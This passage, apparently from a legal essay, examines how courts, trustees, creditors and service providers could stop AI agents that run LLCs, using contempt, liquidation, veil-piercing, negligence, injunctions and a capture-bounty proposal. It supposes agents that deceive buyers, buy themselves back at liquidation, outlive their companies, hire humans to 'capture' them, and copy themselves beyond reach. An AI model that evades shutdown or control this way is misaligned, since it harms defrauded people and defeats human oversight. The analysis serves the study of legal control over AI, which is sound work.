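A person who can't comply with a court order has a defense to contempt, so a judge couldn't jail the founder of Alpha and Beta for failing to hand over a key that the founder never kept. Zurn noted that the officers of a cancelled company can still be called on to answer for it, but Alpha and Beta have no officers. The court could fine the companies, but this would only reduce what their creditors receive.

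An agent might still obey the court, either because its developer trained it to follow lawful orders or because it calculates that cooperation will save the business. In both cases, the court would be relying on the agent's design, because the court cannot punish software.

Courts can also appoint someone to do what the disobedient party won't. If an owner refuses to sign a deed, a court official can sign it instead, and the land registry will accept the signature because it follows court orders. A cryptocurrency network has no equivalent official, so nobody can sign in the agent's place without the key.

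The court can still pressure humans who help the agent. A contractor who moves servers for it despite knowing about a court order risks contempt, as does a lawyer who hides its money. This might not stop the agent, but it would make human help harder to find and more expensive.

### Selling the agent

An AI agent's software can be among its company's most valuable property, and a liquidator usually has a duty to get a good price. In a 2015 opinion, a Delaware judge decided to have a custodian sell TransPerfect, a profitable corporation whose leaders were hopelessly deadlocked, "with a view toward maintaining the business as a going concern" and getting the most for its stockholders. If Alpha had loyal customers and an agent that could serve them, the same approach would favor selling the business with the agent still running.

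Such a sale could still help, because a human buyer could switch the agent off and would have to answer for it in court. But the duty to maximize value doesn't require the trustee to find out who controls the buyer, so the agent could form a third LLC, fund it from the wallet, and try to buy itself. Judges may not notice, because they tend to leave sales to the people they appoint. In a dispute over the company that owned 23 West Bayard Street, the judge dissolved the company but declined to oversee the sale of its property and left that to a liquidating trustee, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts.

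There may also be little to sell. If the agent runs on an AI company's model, Alpha owns only the instructions, the connecting code and the stored records, and the AI company decides whether to serve the buyer. In a Delaware court case about trading software, an expert explained that anyone with moderate computer skills and some knowledge of trading could rebuild the program from retail products and free sources. The judge found that the program had no value as intellectual property and awarded $1 in damages.

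An agent with no resale value could be more likely to survive than a valuable one. A bankruptcy trustee has little reason to spend creditors' money hunting for copies of software that nobody will buy. The trustee can also abandon property that isn't worth selling. Abandoned property normally goes back to the company, which the agent still runs.

Fagan proposes a rule for software that nobody can trace to an owner. Software on a private server would usually go to the server's owner, and software in the cloud would go to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. Fagan wants to bring such software back into productive use quickly, so the rule would often keep an agent running. Fagan suggests paying a bounty for capturing software that does harm.

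A court that wants the agent to stop should therefore say so in the order appointing the trustee. The order could require the trustee to delete every copy within reach, or to sell the agent only to an identified human who agrees to certain conditions. Creditors might object, because deleting a valuable agent would leave less money to pay them. A judge could more easily overrule them if there were evidence that the agent was dangerous, not merely that it had no owner.

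### When nobody is left to receive the surplus

Under the Delaware Code, a company that is winding up pays its creditors first, then members and former members to whom it already owes distributions, and then its current members. Alpha and Beta are each entitled to the other's surplus.

This circle would help the defrauded buyers. Suppose Alpha owns the wallet, somebody recovers the keys, and Alpha has no debts. Alpha's $1.2 million would go to Beta, its only member, and Beta would then have $1.5 million to pay the $600,000 it owes. The buyers would get their money back without having to prove that Alpha took part in the fraud.

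It would also leave about $900,000, before costs, with no obvious owner. Beta has no member once Alpha has distributed its money and Alpha's certificate has been cancelled. The founder could claim the surplus if the operating agreement had preserved a right to payouts, but it did not.

American states have unclaimed-property laws for money whose owner has disappeared. After a waiting period, often between one and five years, whoever holds the money must turn it over to a state. The state keeps it for the owner, who can usually claim it later. These laws work well when a member has moved without leaving an address. They fit less well when a company has no members, although a trustee with $900,000 and nobody to pay would probably ask the court for permission to give it to the state. They also do little while the agent is active, because a bank account that the agent uses every week isn't dormant.

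In the United Kingdom, "dissolution" means the end of the company's existence, which Delaware calls cancellation. Anything the company still owns at that point passes automatically to the Crown or, in some areas, to one of two royal duchies. The Crown can refuse the property. If someone has the company restored to the register, generally within six years, the company can recover the property or its value.

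Under the British rule, the property always has an owner who can be found and contacted. If Alpha were a British company, the Crown would own its agent's software and could ask the cloud providers to delete it. The Crown would also own the cryptocurrency, but couldn't spend it without the key.

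## Veil-piercing: reaching the people behind the company

When an LLC is wound up, its creditors can collect only from what the company owns, and an AI-run LLC may own little or keep its money in a wallet that only the agent can open. Veil-piercing lets creditors collect from an owner as well. Because this puts the owner's savings at risk, which dissolution and winding up mostly don't, it might give the owner a reason to turn the agent off.

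### The two-part test

Judges created veil-piercing, and in most states they still make the rules. Thompson (1991) found in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* that almost every state's corporation statute did not address the subject. Thompson quotes a 1926 opinion in which Benjamin Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, called the problem "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". Judges still describe a company as its owner's "alter ego", "instrumentality" or "dummy", labels that state a conclusion without explaining it.

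The wording varies by state, but most courts apply two tests: whether the owner and the company operated as one (a "unity of interest"), and whether respecting the company's separate existence would allow a fraud or a similar injustice. An unpaid debt alone doesn't meet the second test, because nearly every creditor who asks a court to pierce the veil has one. New York requires a "fraud or wrong", and its appeals courts are still working out what counts, as Skadden's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* explains. A federal court in Delaware held in 1989 that "fraud or something like it is required".

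For the first part, courts look at how the owner treated the company. They ask whether it had enough money for the risks of its business, whether the owner mixed personal and company funds, and whether anyone kept records and held the required meetings. Their lists of factors are long and sometimes contradictory. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, note that courts have counted both paying dividends and failing to pay them as reasons to pierce.

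Courts developed this test for corporations and then applied it to LLCs, which often have one owner and few required formalities. Some judges have adjusted it for LLCs. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), a survey of veil-piercing cases, cites a New York bankruptcy court that put "somewhat less emphasis" on formalities and a New Jersey court that gave less weight to both formalities and the owner's domination of the company. The law firm MG+M argues in *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* that Delaware LLCs need a different analysis altogether, partly because their operating agreements can restrict or remove most of the duties that members and managers owe.

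An AI agent makes the first part of the test harder to prove. It can keep perfect minutes and separate accounts for every company it runs, and an owner who left all the decisions to it can truthfully say that they never dominated the company. A judge could reply that the owner chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have replaced it. That reply is convincing if the owner kept those powers, but much less so otherwise.

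Some states make piercing even harder. For contract debts, Texas requires proof that an owner used the company to commit actual fraud, primarily for the owner's direct personal benefit. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a case in which the court dismissed a veil-piercing claim under that rule but let a separate fraud claim continue. If an agent broke a contract on its own initiative, an honest Texas owner would probably owe nothing.

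### How often courts pierce

Thompson's study, the first large count of veil-piercing cases, covered those on the legal database Westlaw through 1985. Later researchers used the same method on samples of newer cases, and *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* added LLCs.

| Survey | Cases | Period | Pierced | In contract cases | In tort cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 1,583 | Through 1985 | 40.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
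| *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, new sample | 198 | 2006–2014 | 35.4% | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, combined with two earlier studies | 662 | 1986–2014 | 32.5% | 31.2% | 21.0% |

The figures in the table show that plaintiffs succeeded less often in tort cases, which concern wrongs such as injuries, than in contract cases. Many scholars had expected the reverse, because tort victims often never chose to deal with the company, while a supplier could have checked its finances first. Peter Oh's 2010 study of cases from 1658 to 2006 did find slightly more success in tort. Oh counted fraud claims separately, because a plaintiff can often present the same fraud as either a contract or a tort claim. According to *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, Oh's rates for the period of the earlier studies were 52.94 percent in tort and 45.90 percent in contract. Oh left out LLCs, so the study is a less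 direct guide to AI-run ones.

Thompson found no case in which a court pierced the veil of a publicly traded company. Courts also pierced private companies less often when the owner was another company. In the combined sample, they pierced in 20.4 percent of cases against a parent company, compared with 38.7 percent of those against a single individual owner. This helps an operator who uses Meow's arrangement, in which the operator's own company owns the agent's LLC. A creditor would have to pierce the LLC to reach the parent, then pierce the parent to reach the human.

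Governments succeeded in about 53 percent of their cases in the combined sample, and individuals in about 22 percent. A state suing over an agent's conduct may therefore have a better chance than a customer, although the two rarely bring the same kinds of claim.

None of these percentages gives the odds in a particular case. The surveys cover decisions that reached a legal database, and most disputes settle or never become lawsuits. The 2015 survey also left out cases in which the judge merely refused to dismiss a piercing claim before trial. Its tort figure comes from 32 cases, and courts pierced in five of them. State figures rest on even fewer cases. Across three surveys, courts applying the law of Ohio, where the agent Manfred's company, Aineko LLC, is reportedly registered, pierced in 17 of 30 cases. That is too few cases over several decades to show that Ohio is a dangerous place to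 own an AI-run company.

The reasons judges give are also hard to interpret. Courts in the combined sample pierced in 90 percent of cases where they found mixed funds or similar entanglement, and in 88 percent where they found too little capital. These rates may be high partly because judges are more likely to mention such facts when they have already decided to pierce than when they have decided not to.

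### What judges are trying to achieve

Macey and Mitts argue that veil-piercing is a remedy, which courts use for three distinct purposes.

1. To carry out the purpose of a statute. A court may look past the company if an owner would otherwise use it to escape an environmental or pension law.
2. To deal with misrepresentation that falls short of legal fraud, as when an owner leads a lender to believe that the owner will personally repay the company's loan.
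3. To protect the fair treatment of creditors that bankruptcy law aims for. The usual case is an owner who moves money out of a failing company before its creditors can collect.

On this view, mixed funds and missing records matter as evidence of one of these three problems. Thin funding alone would not be enough to pierce the veil. Macey and Mitts found no case in which a court had done so only because a company had too little capital, and they note that legislatures let people form companies with almost no money.

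To test the theory, they classified 1,000 opinions by hand and trained a program to classify 8,380 more. Douglas Barnard and Oh have since repeated the exercise, classifying 1,000 opinions themselves and using newer software, including a large language model, on another 16,202. They report in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that capital and formalities do matter, and that combinations of facts matter more than any single factor.

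The two findings are partly compatible, because thin funding could make the difference in a close case even if it is never enough on its own. A creditor of an AI-run LLC should gather evidence that the company was underfunded, but also look for something worse, such as an owner who took the money out.

The second purpose raises a new problem when the agent, rather than the owner, makes a false statement. Suppose an agent tells a supplier by email that its owner guarantees every order, and the supplier relies on this although the owner never promised it. A court would have to decide whether giving an agent an email account and a sales target makes the owner responsible for what the agent writes.

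### The debt moves and the agent keeps running

A veil-piercing judgment makes another person liable for money the company owes. It doesn't dissolve the company, freeze its bank account or require a cloud provider to do anything. A court can separately order the company to stop an activity. According to an article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, courts could issue such an injunction against an AI-run LLC as they could against any other.

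Veil-piercing can still stop an agent indirectly, but only if a creditor has an unpaid claim and can find the human behind the company. That human must also have enough to lose and be able to turn the agent off. If the agent pays its debts, a court has no reason to pierce the veil, however dangerous the agent is in other ways.

The threat of liability may do more to stop an AI agent than any judgment. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that potential liability to outsiders gives owners a reason to monitor an AI manager, and recommends that they reserve the power to remove it. An owner who follows that advice might stop an agent long before anyone sues, but the threat works only while the LLC has an owner with something to lose.

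### An owner who deployed the agent

Suppose a woman forms an LLC with $2,000, tells an AI agent to sell battery chargers through it, and moves the profits to her personal account every week. A charger burns down a house. The homeowner wins an $800,000 judgment, but the company has only $3,000 and no insurance.

The homeowner has a good case for piercing. The company never had enough money for a business that could start fires, and its owner emptied the account every week. If the court pierced the veil, the owner would owe the $800,000 herself and would probably switch the agent off, if she hadn't already done so when the lawsuit began. If she were rich, she might pay and keep the agent running if it was profitable. The judgment would give her little new reason to switch it off if she had nothing.

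If the owner had bought proper insurance and left the profits in the company, the homeowner would have had a weaker case for piercing the veil, but would also have been more likely to be paid by the insurer or the company. Piercing is therefore most useful against careless owners who are solvent and still hold the password.

Reverse piercing makes a company pay its owner's personal debts. *The Fourth Circuit Suem and Reverse Veil Piercing in Delaware* describes a case in which DIRECTV had a judgment against a man named Coley, the sole member of a Delaware LLC that held more than $5 million of real estate. A federal appeals court let DIRECTV collect from the LLC. Delaware's Court of Chancery recognized reverse piercing in 2021, according to Pileggi (2021), in *Chancery Recognizes Reverse Veil-Piercing*.

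Reverse piercing lets a creditor of an LLC's owner collect from the LLC itself. Against an AI-run LLC, it could come closer to a shutdown than ordinary piercing, because it takes the money that the agent uses to pay for servers. Suppose the homeowner had sued the charger seller personally and won, and the seller had hidden her savings in the LLC. The homeowner could then try to collect from the LLC's accounts.

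Courts disagree about whether to allow reverse piercing. Some federal appeals courts object that it bypasses the normal procedures for collecting a judgment and can hurt innocent shareholders and the company's own creditors (Burke 2023). Lvov (2018), in *Preserving Limited Liability*, adds that unrestricted reverse piercing could make it harder for companies to borrow, since lenders would have to worry about the owners' private debts too. When a company has only one member, the objection about shareholders has little force, but the objection about creditors still applies.

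### A founder who left

Ordinary piercing reaches a company's owners, and a founder who has withdrawn is no longer an owner. Some courts have extended piercing to "equitable owners", people who control a company without formally owning it. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court applying New York law treated a man who held no shares as a company's equitable owner. But it sent the case back because the lower court had found only that he controlled the company, and hadn't decided whether he had used that control to commit a fraud or wrong.

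This would help against a founder who resigned on paper but kept a password and received regular payments from the wallet, but much less against the founder of Alpha and Beta, who kept nothing. A creditor could try to show that the founder left the companies with too little money or took assets out when leaving. Neither seems likely, since the founder left $1.5 million behind.

The doctrine also gives founders an incentive to give up their power to stop the agent. A veto over the agent's decisions, a working password or a right to return would let a founder stop it, but each would also help a creditor prove that the founder still controlled the company. A founder concerned mainly with personal liability might therefore keep none of them. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a power kept only for emergencies as weak evidence of control, but a nervous founder would want that assurance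 in advance.

Even a successful claim would come too late to stop the agent. The founder would have to pay, but would no longer have any way to turn it off.

### Alpha and Beta

Suppose again that Beta owes $600,000 to the buyers of its nonexistent computer parts and that Alpha owns the $1.2 million wallet. Alpha is Beta's only member, so the buyers can ask a court to pierce Beta's veil and make Alpha pay. But piercing Alpha's veil as well would only lead back to Beta, not to a human.

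The buyers may not mind, since Alpha has the money. They could reach that money by ordinary piercing, because Alpha owns Beta, or by reverse piercing, because Beta owns Alpha. They could also try enterprise liability, in which a court treats related companies as a single business and makes each liable for the others' debts. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted this theory in principle in *Mortimer v. McCool* but declined to apply it to the companies in that case. Mondaq's *Piercing the Corporate Veil After Mortimer v. McCool* advises businesses with several companies on how to reduce the risk.

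Enterprise liability suits Alpha and Beta best because the court wouldn't have to decide which of them counts as the owner. One agent makes every decision for both. If it also moved money between them whenever one ran short, the buyers would have the kind of evidence that most often persuades judges. They would still need to show some injustice beyond the unpaid debt, such as the agent having used Beta to collect from customers and Alpha to hold the proceeds.

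Once piercing made Alpha liable for the debt too, and if Alpha didn't pay, the buyers could try to put it into involuntary bankruptcy alongside Beta. If they succeeded, a trustee would have authority over both companies' cloud accounts and could use it to interfere with the software.

The agent could simply pay the $600,000 from the wallet and keep operating with the other half. Once repaid, the buyers would have no further reason to pursue the companies.

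### Suing the deployer directly

A plaintiff can sometimes reach a human without piercing the veil, because members and managers remain liable for their own wrongs. FBT Gibbons' *Corporate Officers Beware* describes a patent case in which the sole founder and owner of a Delaware corporation faced a personal claim for infringement, and the judge did not require veil-piercing.

For an AI agent, the most natural claim is negligence. The victim would argue that the person who deployed the agent failed to take reasonable care, for example by giving it money and tools without testing it, limiting its spending or keeping a way to turn it off. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls tort law society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury, and expects it to be the main way the law governs advanced AI until regulation is stronger.

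Negligence works better than veil-piercing against a founder who has left. A creditor seeking to pierce the veil must show that the founder kept control, but a negligence plaintiff can argue that giving up control was itself careless. Piercing therefore encourages founders to give up control, while negligence reverses that incentive by giving them a legal reason to keep an off switch.

A deployer would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* criticizes this defense when it relies on the novelty or complexity of the exact chain of events. A founder might not predict that an agent would sell computer parts it didn't have, but could predict that an unsupervised agent with a sales target might deceive someone. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argues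 that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI agents, not a fundamental overhaul.

Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which matters for Alpha and Beta. Beta's buyers lost only money, so they might have to prove fraud by the founder, which would require showing that the founder knew about the deception or intended it.

A victim could also try to treat the agent like an employee. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. Software that has no legal duties can't commit one. Even if courts extended the rule to AI agents by analogy, the employer in an AI-run LLC would normally be the LLC, so the victim would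 gain another claim against the company but none against the human behind it.

Direct claims have one clear advantage as a means of shutdown. If a deployer can still control the agent, a court can order the deployer personally to turn it off and enforce that order with fines or jail. A large money judgment would only give the deployer an incentive to turn it off.

All of these claims depend on finding the right person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household whose AI assistant recruits a swarm of other agents to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the swarm has used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the plan. Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every AI action to an identifiable human, who could be liable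 if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. They also think human liability won't be enough, because capable agents will sometimes do harmful things without asking or telling anyone.

### Would other states respect Delaware's shield?

Delaware's draft bill would give the owner of an artificial intelligence company (AIC) much the same liability protection as an LLC's owner has. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that people form such companies so that the owners "are not automatically liable" for the companies' debts. The protection would have exceptions, including for an owner who fails to fund the company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

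In *AI Entities and the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, a post on the *Business Law Prof Blog*, Ann Lipton (2026) doubts that the shield would hold outside Delaware. She is "not bullish" about other states' courts letting Delaware set the liability rules for the whole country. A court deciding whether to pierce generally applies the law of the state where the company formed, under the internal affairs rule. But Lipton notes that a minority of jurisdictions instead use their ordinary rules for choosing which state's law applies, and that some scholars favor that approach. If a Delaware AIC's agent injured someone in one of those jurisdictions, the court might use local law to decide whether the owner had to pay.

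This is a prediction, and most states' courts would still start with Delaware law. But the argument is strongest for strangers injured by an agent, who need it most, because they never agreed to deal with a Delaware company. It also applies to ordinary LLCs that agents run. John Jenkins (2026) also objects to the AIC's purpose, asking in *Alternative Entities* why anyone would want a legal entity designed to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

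Argentina's president, Javier Milei, takes the opposite view. He has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate, and calls limited liability "a precondition for their existence", according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*. The concern behind this is reasonable, because if courts pierced the veil whenever an agent made an expensive mistake, a shopkeeper who let one handle orders could lose a house over a decision that no human made. That risk might deter careful people from using helpful agents, but it would do little to deter careless people with few assets.

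The usual arguments for limited liability only partly apply to companies run by AI agents. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* explains that limited liability saves investors the trouble of watching managers closely. With an AI manager, that is a drawback, because close watching might catch a dangerous agent. Another argument is that creditors can protect themselves, which Thompson notes they can do by charging more or demanding security when a company's owners aren't liable for its debts. This works for a supplier who knows that an AI agent runs a shop, but not for a pedestrian hit by the shop's delivery robot.

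A court could therefore uphold limited liability against suppliers but be more willing to pierce the veil for injured strangers when a company has neither money nor insurance. In *Confronting the Duty to Capitalize in Veil-Piercing*, Michael addresses these victims and considers whether a business owner has a duty to fund the business adequately. Such a rule would do little to discourage lawful use, because an owner could comply by buying insurance if insurers were willing to cover the agent.

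A stricter rule for owners would also make ownerless companies more attractive. Fagan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it when they could program it to do their bidding and then renounce ownership. A founder who fears veil-piercing could reason the same way and set up something like Alpha and Beta.

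## Continuing without the company, or in a new one

Cancelling an LLC leaves its AI agent's servers, wallet keys and other companies untouched. But the agent can no longer do things it could do only in the company's name, such as own a building, sue a supplier or employ people. That would ruin an agent that manages a shop, but might barely affect one that sells digital services for cryptocurrency.

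After cancellation, an agent could carry on without a company or move its business into a new one. There is no well-documented case yet of an agent doing either after a court closed its company. In the closest precedent, the human founders of a cryptocurrency business gave up their LLC on purpose.

### From bZeroX LLC to Ooki DAO

bZeroX LLC ran the bZx Protocol from 2019 to 2021, according to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. The protocol was a set of programs on public blockchains that let people lend cryptocurrency and trade with borrowed money. In August 2021 the LLC transferred all its assets to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) and dissolved, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). From then on, anyone who held the DAO's tokens could propose changes and vote on them. The protocol held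 $80 million at the time, and customers kept using it.

Kyle Kistner, one of the two founders, explained the purpose on a public call. Lawmakers were deciding how to regulate businesses like this one, and he wanted to be sure that when regulators asked the group to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community."

Three months later, a hacker emailed a developer a Word document containing malware, obtained the developer's keys and took about $55 million from users. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but some users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. The business had kept running after its company ended, and it also kept running through a change of name. In December 2021 users were encouraged to move to a successor, the Ooki Protocol, which had its own Ooki DAO, while the original trading products still existed.

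In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, issued an order against bZeroX and its founders, although the LLC had dissolved the year before. It also sued the Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the order held the founders liable both as controllers of the LLC and as members of the DAO. The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's online help chat and a forum post, and the DAO never appeared in court.

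The US District Court for the Northern District of California entered judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* on June 8, 2023. The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading and from registering with the CFTC. It also decided that the DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities trading statute, so the DAO could break that law without being a company. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's head of enforcement, called the decision a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by using a DAO.

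Nineteen users who had lost a combined $1.7 million brought the separate *Sarcuni* case. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership, the legal term for a business that people run together for profit without registering it as anything else. Each partner can owe all of a partnership's debts. In March 2023 the judge allowed this claim to proceed. According to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*, this meant that individual token holders could be liable for what the DAO did. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as apparently the first time a court had considered a DAO's status under state law in any depth.

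The ruling came before any trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge dismissed the claims against the other founder, Tom Bean, and against bZeroX and a related LLC, though the plaintiffs were free to try again. Kistner and two investment firms remained in the case.

Courts are usually reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, but the judge made an exception because the platform existed to serve these users, earlier hacks had made the danger foreseeable, and its creators had allegedly told users that they need never worry about theft. Customers harmed by an AI-run business could make a similar argument if someone had promised them that it was safe.

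The founders of bZeroX lost their limited liability when they gave up the LLC. But both lawsuits depended on there being people in the DAO. A general partnership needs at least two persons who own a business together, and software is not a person. If an AI agent carried on alone after its company ended, a plaintiff would have no partner to sue and would have to look for a human who had deployed the agent or was helping it.

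### Closing the website

The judgment against the Ooki DAO also ordered the DAO to take down its web pages. The same order applied to any company that provided web hosting or domain names for those pages in the United States and had actual notice of the judgment. Those companies also had to preserve documents and tell the CFTC about any other sites the DAO controlled.

Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations* explains that these measures closed the website through which people reached the Ooki Protocol. The trading programs were on public blockchains, where thousands of computers keep copies, and the order gave no instructions to the people who run those computers. Removing a website keeps out most ordinary customers, but it doesn't delete the program, and anyone with the technical knowledge can still use it directly.

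### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is an example of the government acting against the program itself. It is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's deposits, which makes it hard to match withdrawals to deposits. Some people use it for privacy. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in August 2022 the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

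Six users of Tornado Cash sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that Tornado Cash's core contracts were nobody's property. It reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes the right to keep others out. The developers had given up the ability to change these contracts, and after that nobody could alter or delete them, or stop anyone else from using them.

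The Treasury had argued that the programs were at least "contracts" or "services", which its regulations count as property. The court disagreed because a contract needs two parties, and here there was only a program on one side. It compared the program to a tool that people use to perform a service. It also observed that the sanctions had not physically prevented the North Koreans from using the program, since anybody with an internet connection still could. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

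The people behind the program were easier for the law to reach. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. A conviction can punish a developer and warn others, but Storm could not have switched off the core contracts even if a judge had ordered him to.

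Unlike these contracts, a typical AI agent runs on a server that somebody owns and can unplug, and whoever controls the server can keep other people out. *Van Loon* therefore doesn't make an ordinary agent ownerless, even if its company no longer exists. The decision would matter more if an agent's business depended partly on programs that nobody could change. A court could then stop the agent while those programs kept running.

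Some DAO statutes are meant to prevent this. Tennessee's 2022 law requires a smart contract that manages a company to be "capable of being amended", as Miller and Green explain in *Beyond a Reasonable DAOubt*. This rule and a similar one in Wyoming bind only companies that register as DAOs, and Tornado Cash was not a registered company.

### Which outsiders a court can reach

Even if a court can't give orders to software, it can give them to the businesses the software depends on. The main limit is that these businesses are usually not parties to the lawsuit.

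Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the defendant, the defendant's officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only if they have actual notice of the order. A judge can't use the rule to bind the public at large, because outsiders have had no chance to argue their side.

This can protect a company that merely provides a service. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won a court order requiring several people to remove defamatory posts from a consumer-complaints website. When the posts stayed up, the family asked the court to enforce the order against the website's operators. A federal appeals court refused because the operators had done nothing, which didn't count as helping the people who wrote the posts.

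The Ooki judgment covered any US web host or domain registrar that had notice, whether or not it had helped the DAO break the law. Since the DAO never appeared in court, nobody argued that this was too broad. A large cloud provider might make that argument if an order would be expensive to follow. But a court could distinguish *Blockowicz*, because a host that knowingly keeps renting computing power to a forbidden business is doing more than leaving an old post online.

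Different rules apply to money. A creditor who has won a judgment can use garnishment, in which a court orders the bank to pay the creditor from the debtor's account. Freezing the account before judgment is harder. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just to ensure that an ordinary debt can be paid later. Fraud victims who claim that particular money is theirs have a better chance, as do government agencies whose statutes authorize a freeze.

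In criminal cases, prosecutors can get warrants to seize property. The All Writs Act, a federal law from 1789, also lets judges order outsiders to help carry out a court's orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialed. The court noted that the company was not too far removed from the crime, since the suspects were using its lines, and that helping would not be a serious burden. A cloud host whose machines are running a criminal agent would be in much the same position.

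| Outsider | What it can stop | Usual legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments from the company's account | Garnishment after a judgment, an asset freeze in some fraud cases, or a seizure warrant |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Withdrawals of coins that the exchange holds | The same as for a bank, or sanctions |
| Cloud host | Software on its own machines | An injunction, if the host knows of it and is helping the defendant; a warrant; or the host's own terms of service |
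| Domain registrar | The web address that customers use | An injunction like the one in the Ooki case, or the registrar's own terms |
| AI company that supplies the model | The agent's access to the model | Usually the supplier's own terms of service |

Contracts may matter more than court orders in practice. A business that reserves the right to drop customers who break the law doesn't need to wait for a judge. An AI agent usually acts by sending requests to other companies' software through application programming interfaces (APIs), the set channels through which programs exchange instructions. It can't get a plane ticket, for example, if the airline's system rejects the booking. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think this dependence on other firms is a strong form of control, and that it can restrain an agent more effectively than the law restrains a human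 representative.

The argument is convincing for airlines and banks but weaker for computing power, because an agent that loses one host can look for another. US courts also have little power over a foreign host with no business in the country, and the Ooki order was limited to services provided in the United States. Agents may also come to need hosts less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a datacenter, citing an October 2026 publication from the AI company Anthropic.

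All these outsiders can also make mistakes. A bank that receives an order naming Beta LLC will freeze Beta's account, but it has no reason to freeze the account of a company with a different name unless the order describes the agent's other companies or somebody has shown the bank that the same agent runs both companies.

### Letting whoever captures an agent own it

Fagan proposes that untraceable software should usually belong to whoever first gains decrypted access to it. The proposal is modeled on the old rule that a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it, and it might apply to an agent that outlived its company. The new owner could earn money from the software, but would also have to pay its taxes and answer for the harm it does.

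The exception for private servers resembles the rule that bees may belong to the owner of the land where they built their hive. Fagan doesn't extend the exception to cloud hosts. Amazon may own the machine a stray agent runs on, but it did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

Fagan also rejects automatic government ownership. A law making the state the owner of all ownerless AI wouldn't give officials the password, and would discourage private hunters from looking for it. The government or a charity would pay the bounty for harmful agents, and a hunter could collect it for either capturing or destroying the software.

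Fagan applies the capture rule when an agent can no longer be traced to its creator. In one example where the agent can be traced, a company's AI secretly starts a second business using the company's inventions. Fagan would give that business to the company, because the company's original investment made it possible. A creator who openly abandoned an agent would therefore find it hard to disown.

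The proposal would give plaintiffs someone to sue, which is an advantage over the position after *Sarcuni*. It would also cost the public little, since hunters would pay for their own searches and the government would pay only for results. Fagan acknowledges that several hunters might waste effort chasing the same agent.

The first of the more serious difficulties is that an agent can be copied. Fagan favors decrypted access as a test of ownership because it is easy to check whether a person controls the code. This works for an elk, since there is only one of it. But a hunter who captures one copy of an agent may leave five others running, and the test would let a different person own each copy. A bounty for "the agent" would have to say whether it covers one copy or requires proof that none is left, which may be impossible to provide.

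Second, breaking into a server is a crime in the United States. Fagan says the law could change to permit the capture of untraceable AI. But a hunter often can't know whether an agent is ownerless until after breaking in. If the agent belonged to a hospital, for example, the hunter would have broken into the hospital's system by mistake. A licensing system in which a judge approved each capture in advance would reduce this risk but slow the hunters down.

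The incentives could also fail. A person could release an agent anonymously and then collect the bounty for catching it. An agent with a large wallet would attract hunters even without a bounty, but once they had the money they might not bother to capture the software. Because the rule doesn't restrict whom a hunter works for, an agent could pay somebody to "capture" it and become its lawful owner.

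Paying the bounty only for the verified destruction of agents that an official had already listed as dangerous would deal with some of these problems. It would also give up much of Fagan's goal of returning useful software to use. The bounty is the more promising half of the proposal for shutting agents down, while the ownership rule is better for finding someone to tax.

### Why LoPucki thinks companies are easy to replace

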